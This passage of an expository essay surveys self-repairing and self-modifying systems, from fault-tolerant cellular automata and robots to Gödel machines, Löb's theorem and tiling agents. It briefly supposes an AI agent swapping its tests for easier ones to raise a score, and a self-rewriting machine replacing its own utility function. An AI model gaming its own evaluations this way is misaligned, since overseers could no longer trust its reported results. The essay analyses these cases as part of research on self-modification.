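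A finite grid eventually loses its memory. If the east edge joins the west edge and the north edge joins the south, a single row of wrong cells running all the way round is stable, because each cell in it gets two wrong votes, its own and its eastern neighbour's. With enough time, random mistakes will produce such a row, and then more of them. However, Gács says that for the known automata that keep their memory on an infinite grid, the time before a finite grid loses its memory seems to grow exponentially with the grid's size.

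Toom's rule by itself only stores information, but it can also be used to protect a computation. Gács describes a three-dimensional machine that simulates a one-dimensional computer, with each of the computer's cells copied many times across its own plane. At each step, the machine first applies Toom's rule within every plane to correct errors, then applies the computer's own rule along the lines that run from plane to plane. The chance that any cell is wrong stays below a constant times the noise rate, so here too the failure rate of the parts sets the remaining level of error. Nobody could build this machine at an arbitrary size, because every correction gives off heat and each cell would need its own way to get rid of it.

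### What Gács proved in one dimension

In a single line of cells, an island has no corners. At a boundary such as 000111, the nearby cells look the same whether the 1s are an island among 0s or the 0s are an island among 1s. The *positive rates conjecture* stated that every one-dimensional automaton with noise must eventually lose all information about its starting state. Gács (1986) refuted it for cells that update simultaneously, and his later paper extended the result to cells that update at different times.

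His automaton organizes itself in levels. A block of neighbouring cells, which he calls a colony, jointly simulates one cell of a second automaton. Colonies of those simulated cells simulate the cells of a third, and so on. A simulated cell goes wrong only if at least two faults occur close together, so if the fault rate on one level is ε, the rate on the next is roughly ε². Ignoring constants, a fault rate of one in a thousand on the lowest level becomes one in a million on the second and one in a trillion on the third. A cell at a boundary lacks information about the larger pattern, which the higher levels supply.

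For a line of N cells, Gács bounded the probability that a stored symbol is wrong at time t by

d·ε + t·ε^h(N),

where d is a constant and h(N) grows with the length of the line. The second term increases with time, but a longer line makes it shrink very quickly. The first term doesn't change with time or length. It is the equivalent of von Neumann's floor, and it means that the symbol may be wrong at any given moment even if the line never forgets it.

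The stability bound for Gács's automaton guarantees nothing once d·ε exceeds 1, so *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) overstates the result when it says the automaton is stable against any amount of noise. The automaton's behavior at higher noise is still unclear. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025), which builds on Gács's automaton, leaves open how many times the automaton switches between retaining and losing information about its initial state as noise increases.

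Gács's construction handles different kinds of damage in different ways. A colony holds three things: the information it processes, the structure that coordinates its members (such as each cell's address), and the program that determines which automaton it simulates. Ordinary error-correcting codes can restore the information. If the structure is visibly inconsistent, the conflicting cells become vacant and their neighbours rebuild them. Some structural damage looks normal from close up, such as a complete new colony where halves of two old ones used to be. Gács compares such cases to viruses and cancer. His rules treat these misplaced colonies as legitimate, because they can be removed only with their own participation.

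Gács had no method for repairing damage to the program. A colony with an altered program would keep working smoothly but simulate the wrong automaton. He therefore took the program out of the colonies and built it into the rule that every cell follows. In his model, faults "change the local state but not the local transition function". The same is true of Toom's grid. Both systems survive faults anywhere in their state, indefinitely and without any reliable cell, but only because faults cannot change their rule.

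### Self-stabilization, and damaged code

Computer scientists study a related kind of recovery in networks of machines. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), Edsger Dijkstra called a system self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state from any starting state and never leaves the legitimate states afterwards. In the terms used for optimizing systems, the legitimate states are the target set, and the basin of attraction contains every possible state. The definition assumes that the system has enough time to recover after the last fault, whereas in Toom's grid faults keep arriving.

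Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines that should take turns, so that exactly one of them may act at any time. In a ring of four, each machine holds a number from 0 to 3. Machines 2, 3 and 4 may each act when their number differs from the previous machine's, and they act by copying the previous machine's number. Machine 1 may act when its number equals machine 4's, and it acts by adding one to its own number (going from 3 back to 0).

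Suppose a fault leaves the numbers 2, 0, 3, 1. Machines 2, 3 and 4 may all act, though only one machine should be able to. If machine 2 goes first, it copies the 2 and the numbers become 2, 2, 3, 1. Machine 3 then copies it too, giving 2, 2, 2, 1, and only machine 4 may act. Machine 4 copies the 2, which makes all the numbers equal, so only machine 1 may act. It changes its number to 3, and from then on the turn passes round the ring in order. Any other sequence of moves also ends with a single turn going round. The ordinary rules for taking turns also do the repair, so no part of the ring detects the fault or switches to a repair mode.

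The ring can recover from any combination of numbers, but not from damage to the rules. If a fault gives machine 1 the same copying rule as the rest, the numbers soon become equal. Then no machine differs from the one before it, so none may act and the ring stops for good. The proof assumes that each machine's program is intact, just as Gács assumes that the transition function is intact.

In an ordinary computer, the program sits in the same memory as the data, so an electrical disturbance can damage either. *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems* (2008), by Shlomi Dolev and Reuven Yagel, describes ways to recover from such damage. In the simplest design, a hardware timer regularly sends the processor an interrupt that software cannot block. The processor then copies a fresh operating system from read-only memory over the old one and restarts. Another design replaces only the code and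 checks whether the data are consistent, so the computer doesn't lose all its work each time.

In *Dynamic Level Sets*, Fiske (2026) defines healing as one part detecting that a change has stopped the system from doing its task, and another part changing the system back. This definition fits many systems of this kind, but it leaves open what happens when either part is damaged. Dolev and Yagel's simplest design has no detector to break, because it reinstalls the operating system whether or not something is wrong. But it still needs the timer, the read-only memory and the processor's basic circuits to survive, and it cannot repair them. These parts are at least few and simple, and ordinary software cannot overwrite them.

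### Robots that find another way to walk

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006), was an early demonstration that a robot may be able to adapt to a broken leg, which it cannot replace from a copy in memory. Their four-legged robot had eight motorized joints and no fixed description of its own body. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. It then chose a next movement for which the remaining candidates predicted different results, so that each trial was informative. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out a way of walking. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the same process produced a model with a shorter leg and a gait to suit it.

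In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully and colleagues (2015) had a damaged six-legged robot find a new gait without first diagnosing the damage. Before the robot took a step, they used a simulation of it undamaged to map about 13,000 gaits and their speeds. After an injury, the robot tried the gait that the map rated highest and measured its actual speed. It then adjusted the predicted speeds of similar gaits and tried the most promising one, repeating this until it found a gait nearly as fast as the highest speed still predicted for any gait. This usually took less than two minutes, even with a leg missing.

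Both robots learn to walk again with a different gait, but the leg stays broken, so neither case is self-repair in the strict sense. They are closer to self-modification, because the robot replaces the rule by which it moves its legs. A search program finds the new gait, and it needs working sensors and enough working motors to do so. Bongard's robot also needs the program that builds its models to be intact, and Cully's needs its map of gaits. Damage to the computer that runs the search would end the recovery in either case.

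### Robots that replace their parts

Lipson later worked on robots that restore the body itself. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots out of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar extends from 28 cm to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end that connects to other bars at almost any angle. Three bars can make a triangle or a three-pointed star, and six can make a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron can pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick, which makes it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

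In one experiment, robots crawled off a 30 cm ledge so that the impact would pull their bars apart. The magnets joining the bars give way before anything else, so the bars stayed intact. The triangle often held together. Once it broke and reconnected as a star, and another time it failed to re-form before the attempt had to end. Several attempts with the star failed because its bars rolled away. The largest robot, a triangle joined to a star, split into its two halves, and the star landed on top of the triangle. The star crawled off and reconnected at one corner, then at the other after four more minutes of manoeuvring. Wyder and colleagues describe one successful recovery for each of the three shapes but give no success rate.

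In another experiment, a robot replaced a bar that no longer worked. When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts and pulls in its magnets, which releases it from the robot. Wyder and colleagues compare this to programmed cell death in animals. The robot, a tetrahedron with a walking stick, first attached itself to a spare bar on the ground. Its old stick then shut down in this way, fell off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new bar and was walking with it a little over six minutes into the recording.

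The body does return to its earlier shape here using its own motors, but in all the physical experiments a person at a keyboard controlled the robots by choosing movements or starting short scripts. Wyder and colleagues' rule for robot metabolism forbids active physical help from outside, except from robots made of the same parts, but it doesn't forbid outside control. These robots therefore repair themselves only if we count the operator as part of the system, and the operator is then its most important component. If the system is only the bars, the operator repairs it, using the robot's own body as the tool.

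It is hard to say how much the operator contributed. Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the bars moved at random. The bars formed the combination of triangle and star in 44.3% of the runs, partly because they started in favourable positions, but they never formed a tetrahedron. Forming one physically took 37 attempts, during which the experimenters adjusted the surroundings and the operator learned the controls. Wyder and colleagues conclude that with enough time the bars could "grow" even by acting randomly. That may be true, but a repair process that has to wait for the right random movements would be of little use to a damaged robot. The researchers plan to replace the operator with learned controllers, which would run on hardware that can also fail.

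### Cells that share a neural network

Simulated cells can already repair themselves without an operator. In a *neural cellular automaton*, the update rule is a small neural network that every cell uses to compute its next state from its own current state and those of its neighbours. Earlier researchers had evolved self-repairing automata by trial and selection. *EngramNCA* (2025) mentions one by Miller from 2004 that produced the pattern of a French flag. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the growing version, in which they trained the network until a single seed cell grew into a chosen picture, such as a lizard. They erased parts of the picture during training so that the network also learned to fill them in.

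The obvious resemblance to a regrowing tree doesn't show that the two work alike. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics of Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that few studies have analysed the dynamics of these systems, and that nobody can judge the comparison with living things without such an analysis.

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) measured what changes while a cellular automaton's picture repairs itself. After local damage, activity rose over a broad area around the wound. Transfer entropy, which measures how much one cell's past helps predict another's next state, became mainly inward near the wound and outward further away. During recovery, more information was duplicated across cells, and less was available only by combining several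 cells. Von Neumann's circuits also rely on duplicated information, but he designed the duplication, while the automaton's effect came from training. The measurements alone don't establish that the extra redundancy causes the repair.

How well a system can repair itself depends on its training and on the size of the damage. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) had to change the training procedure before its automata could reliably regrow damaged areas of a texture, and regrowth became less reliable as the radius of the damage increased. Their basin of attraction is therefore large but limited, unlike that of Dijkstra's ring, which includes every state.

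In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), each cell of a three-dimensional shape explicitly reports either that its neighbours are intact or that there is damage in one of six directions. The cells receive information about which shape they belong to, since a missing corner in one shape may be a normal edge in another. After training on shapes with round or cubic pieces cut out, they detected damage correctly more than 90% of the time for every type of shape tested. The same system can guide the recovery of a whole shape from a few seed cells. Detecting and restoring, the two halves of Fiske's definition, are thus spread over all the cells, so losing some cells doesn't remove either function.

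In all these automata, the surviving cells restore the pattern of states, so at least a few cells and the neural network have to remain. When an experimenter erases half of a simulated lizard, the network's weights are untouched because they are stored outside the grid. A tree has no such protection, since its DNA is inside the cells that the saw cuts through. A fair comparison would give each simulated cell its own copy of the weights and let the damage reach those copies too. Neighbouring cells could then compare their copies and take a vote, but the code for comparing them would also have to be stored somewhere.

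## Can a system change every part of itself?

Wherever a system keeps the code for its own repairs, some process must run that code, and a system that could change everything about itself would have to change that process too. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), argued in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) that no machine can change its own organization.

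### Ashby's argument and the homeostat

In a 1961 handout quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine*, Ashby defined a machine as "a set of states closed under a mapping". The mapping assigns each state a next state from the same set. Ashby used a machine's *organization* to mean this mapping.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, summarizes the argument in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. Suppose a machine's organization changes, so that the same state leads to one successor on Monday and another on Tuesday. Some variable must differ between the two days. If that variable is outside the machine, such as a dial somebody turned, the machine did not change itself. If we count the dial as part of the machine, its position is part of the state, so the machine was in different states on the two days, and a single unchanged mapping covers both states.

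Ashby had built a machine in the 1940s that seems to be a counterexample. His *homeostat* had four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to currents from all four. When a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions, which changed how the unit responded to the others. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. The machine went through some of its 390,625 combinations until one kept the needles within bounds. If somebody then reversed a connection, it searched again.

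A homeostat with one needle and two switch positions illustrates the argument. The needle starts at 1, and the switch starts in a position that doubles the reading at each step. The reading goes to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, which is over the limit of 10, so the switch moves to a position that halves the reading. The reading then falls to 8, 4, 2 and so on towards zero. Someone who watches only the needle sees 8 followed by 16 the first time and by 4 the second, and concludes that the machine has reorganized itself. But when the switch position is counted as part of the state, "8 and doubling" and "8 and halving" are different states, and each always leads to the same next state.

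Fifteen years earlier, in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) had argued that the nervous system is determinate and still reorganizes itself spontaneously, though many people denied that a machine could do both. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined the term "self-organizing system" to show that this was possible. His explanation was that some variables stay constant for long periods and then jump, as a switch does. While such a variable is constant, an observer can easily mistake it for part of the machine's organization, so when it jumps, the organization appears to change.

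Ashby's two papers use the same notion of organization and are compatible. In 1947 he showed that a part of a machine can get a new organization without outside help, and in 1962 that the whole machine, including the switch, cannot. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, notes that Ashby in 1962 still allowed a part to be self-organizing within a larger machine. Ashby objected to the idea that a machine could turn its own bad organization into a good one, but not to calling a system self-organizing when its separate parts join up.

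### A computer that rewrites its program

The homeostat's switches were separate from its needles, but a stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Suppose the memory holds a counter, set to 0, and three instructions. The first adds 1 to the counter. The second overwrites the first with "subtract 1" if the counter equals 3. The third sends the computer back to the first. The counter rises to 3, then falls to 0 and below.

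The computer changed its rule if we call the counter the state and the program the rule, but if we call the whole memory the state, the only rule is the one in the processor's circuits, which is to fetch the next instruction and carry it out. That rule did not change, as Ashby's argument requires.

But by that standard, all computers with the same processor have the same organization, whether they play chess or calculate wages, and even a programmer does not change it by installing new software. So Ashby's "organization" is too coarse to determine whether an AI agent has modified itself. Shalizi also doubts that most people use "self-organization" in Ashby's sense. The argument does not refute the definition of self-modification as a change in rules, because the instruction "add 1" was one of the program's rules and the computer replaced it.

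Ashby's argument rules out a closed machine that changes the law covering its complete state. Adding random events doesn't avoid this, because the fixed law then gives the probability of each next state instead of a single successor. But the argument doesn't show that any component has to stay fixed. In the example, the fixed law corresponds to a component, the processor, but a computer with a robot arm could install a different processor in itself. The processor's circuits would then be part of the state, and the fixed law would be physics, which is not part of the computer. The regress of checkers in the square-root program suggested that some part of any such system has to stay fixed, but Ashby's argument supports only the weaker claim that some law has to.

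A machine under a fixed law can still get better at something. Ashby, in a passage quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, wrote that every machine selects some states over others as it goes to equilibrium. The homeostat selected switch settings in this way. Shalizi points out that Ashby overstated the principle, since some systems never settle.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A system might also try to change every part at once by building a complete successor. If it works from a description of itself, that description seems to have to cover everything in the system, including the description. It would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

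Von Neumann solved this problem in lectures in the late 1940s. His machine has a constructor, which can build any machine from a description on a tape, a copier, which can duplicate any tape, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. The tape describes all three parts but not itself. The constructor first reads the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine then has everything its parent had, including a tape.

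The same method works in English:

Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks: "Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints all of it, including the quotation. The words outside the quotation marks serve as instructions and the words inside as data. Living cells similarly use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

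The two uses of the tape also explain which changes last. If an accident alters the tape's description of the copier, the constructor builds an altered copier and the parent's copier duplicates the altered tape. Later generations then inherit the change if they can still reproduce. If an accident alters the copier but not the tape, the offspring gets a normal copier.

Some parts are harder to change than others. Suppose the tape describes a new constructor that reads a different code. The parent builds this constructor correctly but gives it a tape in the old code, which it can't read, so the line dies out. The lineage could still change its code in stages, first with a constructor that reads both codes, then with a translated tape, and finally with a constructor that reads only the new code.

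### Koch's rules, mechanisms and criteria

Von Neumann's machine builds whatever its tape describes without checking whether the result is an improvement. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) separates three roles in a system that does check. *Rules* govern what the system does, *modification mechanisms* change the rules, and *evaluation criteria* determine which changes the system keeps. In a neural network under training, the weights are rules and the training algorithm is a modification mechanism. The evaluation criterion is the loss function, a measure of error that training reduces.

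Koch sorts self-modification into four regimes by the deepest part that changes:

| Regime | What changes | Human example | Artificial example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Only the state | Pulling a hand away from heat | A program that follows a fixed table |
| Local | A low-level rule | Learning to associate a bell with food | A training algorithm adjusts the weights |
| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | Switching from sorting cards by colour to sorting by shape | A system redesigns its own training algorithm |
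| Evaluative | An evaluation criterion | An experience that changes what a person values | No uncontroversial example, according to Koch |

The training algorithm in the table counts as self-modification only if the system boundary includes it. Koch adds that widening the boundary changes which system we are discussing but does not make the network any more self-modifying. The time span also matters. A withdrawal reflex is fixed over a few seconds, but training can change the spinal circuits behind reflexes.

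A change can also be blind or reflexive, whatever its depth. It is *reflexive* if the system represents the part being changed and that representation helps to cause the change. Otherwise it is *blind*. The homeostat reorganizes blindly, since it contains no model of its own wiring. An agent that reads its instructions, finds a mistake and corrects it makes a reflexive change. A program that altered its own learning algorithm at random would make a deep but blind change.

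A system can represent a part of itself and still be unable to change it. Koch's example is a person who receives a complete map of the connections in her brain but can't adjust a single synapse. People can usually describe their goals and strategies much better than they can describe how they recognize a face, but even what they say about their goals and strategies can be wrong. Koch cites an experiment in which people explained choices they had never made. Engineers can often read and edit every weight in an AI system, but the system itself may have no such access. Koch suggests that some AI systems could come to have good access to their own workings and little to their aims, the opposite of people, though he doesn't think current systems establish this.

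### Two tests for what changed

When a system starts to behave differently, its behaviour alone doesn't show which part changed. Koch proposes two tests but has not yet run either.

One way to tell a local change from a structural one is to give the system new tasks. After a local change, the system should have new information but learn as it did before. After a structural change, it should learn differently across many tasks. For example, a chess program that has adopted a new opening should learn draughts at its usual speed, while one that has changed how it learns from defeats should learn draughts faster or more slowly.

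By Koch's test, the square-root program makes a less obvious structural change when the halving rule cuts its step size. The change might look local because the step size is just a number in memory, but it makes the program converge more slowly on this problem and others like it.

The other test, for reflexive change, would separately measure what the system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation helps cause the change. If an engineer finds a pattern in a network's activity that matches one of the network's rules, she has shown only that she can read the rule there. To show reflexive change, she would have to alter the pattern and find that the system then modifies itself differently.

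### What has to stay stable during an evaluation

Koch proposes a principle he calls *local evaluative closure*, which holds that some standard of comparison must stay stable while a system definitely selects one change over another. That standard can change later.

Suppose an agent has two candidate versions of its code. One scores 70 on the agent's tests. The agent then replaces the tests with easier ones, and the other version scores 80. The scores don't show which version is better, because they come from different tests. The agent can compare the versions by running both on either set, and it can still change the tests again afterwards.

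This principle is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition of comparing two things, but it applies only when something does the comparing. A criterion can also drift without any decision, because the surroundings change. Koch describes two other ways a criterion can change. A person can commit to an experience that she expects will change her preferences in ways she can't foresee, and a system that can copy itself can try a new criterion on a copy and judge the results by its old one. In both cases the person or system uses the old criterion to decide whether to begin, so a decision to go ahead doesn't show that the new criterion is better by any other standard.

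Koch's stable part, a standard of comparison, needs to last for only one selection and can then be replaced, whereas Ashby's mapping is permanent and covers the whole machine. In practice, systems often keep the same standard. Koch notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, still uses selection criteria that come from outside it.

### Perrier's theorem

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) examines what happens to a system's description of itself when an update changes the tests behind that description. Suppose a coding agent passes 70% of its tests, records this figure in its notes, and then replaces half of the tests with harder ones. The new version's notes still contain the 70% figure. If the agent had replaced the tests before recording its score, it might have recorded 45%. The two orders produce different descriptions even though the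 agent is equally good at coding in both cases.

Two operations *commute* if their order makes no difference. Perrier writes U for the update, D for the tests by which the system tells its features apart, and R for its self-description. He treats all three as linear operations on the system's states, so UR means describing first and updating second. Suppose R is built from D and operations that commute with U, using only sums, multiples and products. Perrier proves that UR − RU is then a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. If the update and the tests commute, every term is zero, so the update and the self-description commute too. If the update and the tests don't commute, the update and the self-description usually don't either.

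The proof is short and relies on a product rule like the one in calculus. For any two operations X and Y,

U(XY) − (XY)U = (UX − XU)Y + X(UY − YU).

Applying this rule repeatedly breaks the self-description into its ingredients, and only the tests contribute anything.

The word "usually" is necessary because the terms can cancel. Let the state be a pair of numbers, such as (3, 5). The update swaps them, and the test changes the sign of the second. Testing and then updating gives (−5, 3), while updating and then testing gives (5, −3), so the two don't commute. But if the self-description consists of applying the test twice, it leaves the pair unchanged, and the order of describing and updating makes no difference. Even when the terms don't cancel in general, the two orders can agree for particular states.

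Perrier concludes that nothing unconditionally secures such a system's identity through its updates, but the theorem doesn't show that much. The agent that now scores 45% has a description that is accurate by its new tests, and it can delete the old figure. Perrier also shows that a feature can survive both the update and the tests if it is also unaffected by UD − DU. This condition rules out some candidates but not all. The theorem covers only self-descriptions built from tests in the required way, and Perrier says that some systems represent themselves differently.

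### The comparison with the liar

Perrier calls these self-modifying systems "the Liar writ large", after the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. In his formal version, the paradox arises when the pointing operation, performed by the word "this", leads from the sentence back to itself. In that case a certain pair of operations commutes, but in the theorem the problem arises from a pair that does not commute.

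The comparison rests on an analogy and does not follow from the theorem. In the analogy, something outside an operation ordinarily separates the operation from its object. For the sentence, Perrier says this is the linguistic context, and for the self-modifying system it is the tests, which the system can now change. The analogy is loose. "This sentence has five words" also refers to itself, but it is simply true. The coding agent's two scores don't contradict each other either, because they come from different tests.

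### Changing the rules of Nomic

A closer parallel to the liar can arise in Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982. On each turn a player proposes a change to the rules, and everyone votes on it. Under Suber's starting rules a change at first needs a unanimous vote, but the players can change the voting rule too. Some rules start out "immutable", but the players can amend them after voting unanimously to make them mutable. Given enough turns, the players can replace every starting rule.

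Suppose five players have adopted simple majority voting, and one of them proposes to bring back unanimity, starting with the present vote. Three vote in favour. If the proposal passes, this vote required all five players, so it fails. If it fails, majority voting still applies, and three votes are enough for it to pass. This is a contradiction like the liar paradox, and it arises because the proposal would change the rule that decides whether it passes.

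If three of the five players vote for the opposite change, from unanimity to majority voting with immediate effect, both outcomes are consistent. The proposal passes under the new rule and fails under the old one, and it doesn't determine which rule governs the vote.

Suber's starting rules prevent both problems because no change may take effect until the vote on it is complete. The old voting rule therefore decides whether to adopt the new one. This is an example of local evaluative closure, and it would apply even if the players voted to replace the whole rulebook at once.

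Nomic also counts against Berrisford's claim that a system makes no sense if the roles in it include changing those roles. His example is two tennis players who want to change the rules of their match. They have to stop playing to agree on the change, and in his view they are acting in a different, higher system while they do so. In Nomic, changing the rules is an ordinary move, so the players never have to leave the game. Berrisford is right that chaos would follow if all the players altered their own roles whenever they liked, but Nomic avoids this with a vote and a delay.

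Changing everything in turn can still fail if the changes come in the wrong order. If the players repeal the voting rule before they adopt a replacement, they may have no way to adopt one. Koch similarly points out that damage to the mechanism that revises rules can leave a system unable to notice or correct later mistakes. Every intermediate version therefore needs a working way to make the next change, as von Neumann's machine would while it switched codes. Suber's starting rules provide for this kind of failure. If further play becomes impossible, the first player who can't complete a turn wins.

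## How could a system know that a rewrite of itself is an improvement?

Players of Nomic can keep the game playable through any number of rule changes and still make it worse. A system that rewrites itself faces the same risk, so it needs a way to judge a rewrite before relying on it. It can try to prove that the rewrite is better, or test it. Either way, as Koch argued, some standard has to stay stable during the comparison.

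Testing a rewrite is more familiar than proving that it is an improvement, but testing is awkward when the aim is to do well over a whole lifetime. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, pointed out that fully testing one program would take up the entire lifetime and leave no time to try another. A proof could show that a rewrite is better before the system runs it.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a design for a computer that changes its software only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Its initial software has two parts. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs.

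The proofs start from axioms stored in the software. Some axioms specify how each instruction changes the computer's memory, and others cover arithmetic, probability and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Others define the utility function, which might be the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The axioms also give the initial contents of the memory, including the software itself. The software can contain this description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text, much as von Neumann's machine can copy its own tape.

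The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step. Shorter techniques get more time. If there are two possible instructions, for example, a technique of three instructions has a weight of 1/8, which gives it one step in the third phase of the search, two in the fourth and 128 in the tenth. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant times as long as the fastest suitable technique would take alone. But for a technique of 100 instructions, that constant is around 10³⁰.

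Along with each proof, the searcher holds a candidate program that would rewrite the software. The machine may run the candidate only after proving a statement of this form:

utility if the candidate takes over at time t > utility if it does not.

The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. If the candidate does not take over, the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites, so the machine compares the candidate with everything that search might still find. Suppose a candidate would add 100 units of reward but delete the proof searcher, while the current searcher would find a rewrite worth 300 units within the hour. The inequality is then false, and the machine should wait. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, the machine could adopt it now and look for the better one afterwards.

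Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", meaning that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The new software may still be far from the best program for the job, since the searcher might find that program too late or never.

### What the machine can rewrite, and what it takes for granted

The machine can rewrite all of its software. It might speed up the proof searcher or add useful theorems to its axioms. It might spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware, if it can prove that this will increase its utility. In an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the greatest reward, it may delete the searcher. It can also replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. It cannot change memory that only the hardware can write to, such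 as the clock.

Perrier's description of the Gödel machine as proving benefit against a fixed background holds for any single decision, but the machine can later revise its axioms and even the form of the statement it has to prove. Perrier also cites an observation that anyone who builds such a machine must either declare some evaluator fixed or accept an endless loop of evaluators.

The optimality theorem assumes that the designer can formalize the utility function and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But what the axioms imply about a rewrite must also be true. If the axioms state that the memory never fails, but a stray particle flips a bit, a rewrite that the machine has "proved" to be an improvement may be a disaster even if the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber recognizes that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version of the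 machine whose proofs yield probabilities.

The machine also has to ignore improvements that it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss some proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much in such cases either. That is hard to accept, because programmers improve software every day by trying out changes they rarely prove anything about.

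Some improvements look easy to prove, but proving them still requires the machine to have grounds for trusting proofs it has not yet found. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Whatever the exact utilities are, the gain should outweigh the moment it takes to install the rewrite. But the proof has to assume that the searcher's future results are worth having. If the searcher were about to prove something false and act on it, making it faster would only do the damage sooner.

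### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that severely limits this kind of trust. Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or any stronger system whose axioms a computer can list. *Löb's theorem* states that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's methods yield a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P".
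2. Suppose T proves S. A computer can check that proof, so T also proves "T proves S". Combining this with S, T proves P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 3, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
5. By step 2, T proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

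### Why an agent would reject its own equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, worked out what this means for an agent that builds successors. They call agents "tiling" if they approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like repeating tiles.

Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal, G. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can't predict which action the successor will choose. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if it has proved "if b, then G". To conclude that the successor will achieve G, the agent needs the following for every possible action b:

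if T proves "if b, then G", then it is true that if b, then G.

By Löb's theorem, the agent's theory T can prove "if T proves that action b achieves goal G, then b achieves G" only if T already proves that b achieves G. The agent would therefore have to show in advance that every action open to the successor achieves the goal, including the bad ones. This *Löbian obstacle* prevents the agent from approving a successor whose reasoning is exactly as reliable as its own.

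The obstacle applies only to proofs that the agent has not seen. If the successor submitted each proof for approval, the agent could follow the same steps to the same conclusion. But the successor would then have to wait for the agent to read each proof, and an agent that has overwritten itself cannot read them. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

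The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let level 0 be Peano arithmetic. Level 1 adds axioms stating that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 does the same for level 1, and so on. An agent at level 5 can then trust a successor at level 4, which can trust one at level 3. After five rewrites the agent is at level 0, with no lower level left for a successor. A designer could start at level one million, but the levels would still run out, and each successor could prove less than its predecessor. Adding infinite levels above all the finite ones doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels still ends.

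### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an infinite series of systems, each of which proves that the next is *sound*, meaning that everything the next system proves is true. With such a series, each agent in an endless line of successors could apparently trust the one after it.

To see the problem, suppose that a different agent is in charge each day, and that the agents' goal is for one of them to eventually press a button. Each agent can press it or leave the job to the next day's agent, and it leaves the job whenever it can prove that the button will still be pressed. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone presses the button, and that such a proof will be available because tomorrow's agent can always press the button itself. Since today's agent trusts tomorrow's proofs, it has proved that the button will be pressed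 even if it waits, so it waits. Each later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

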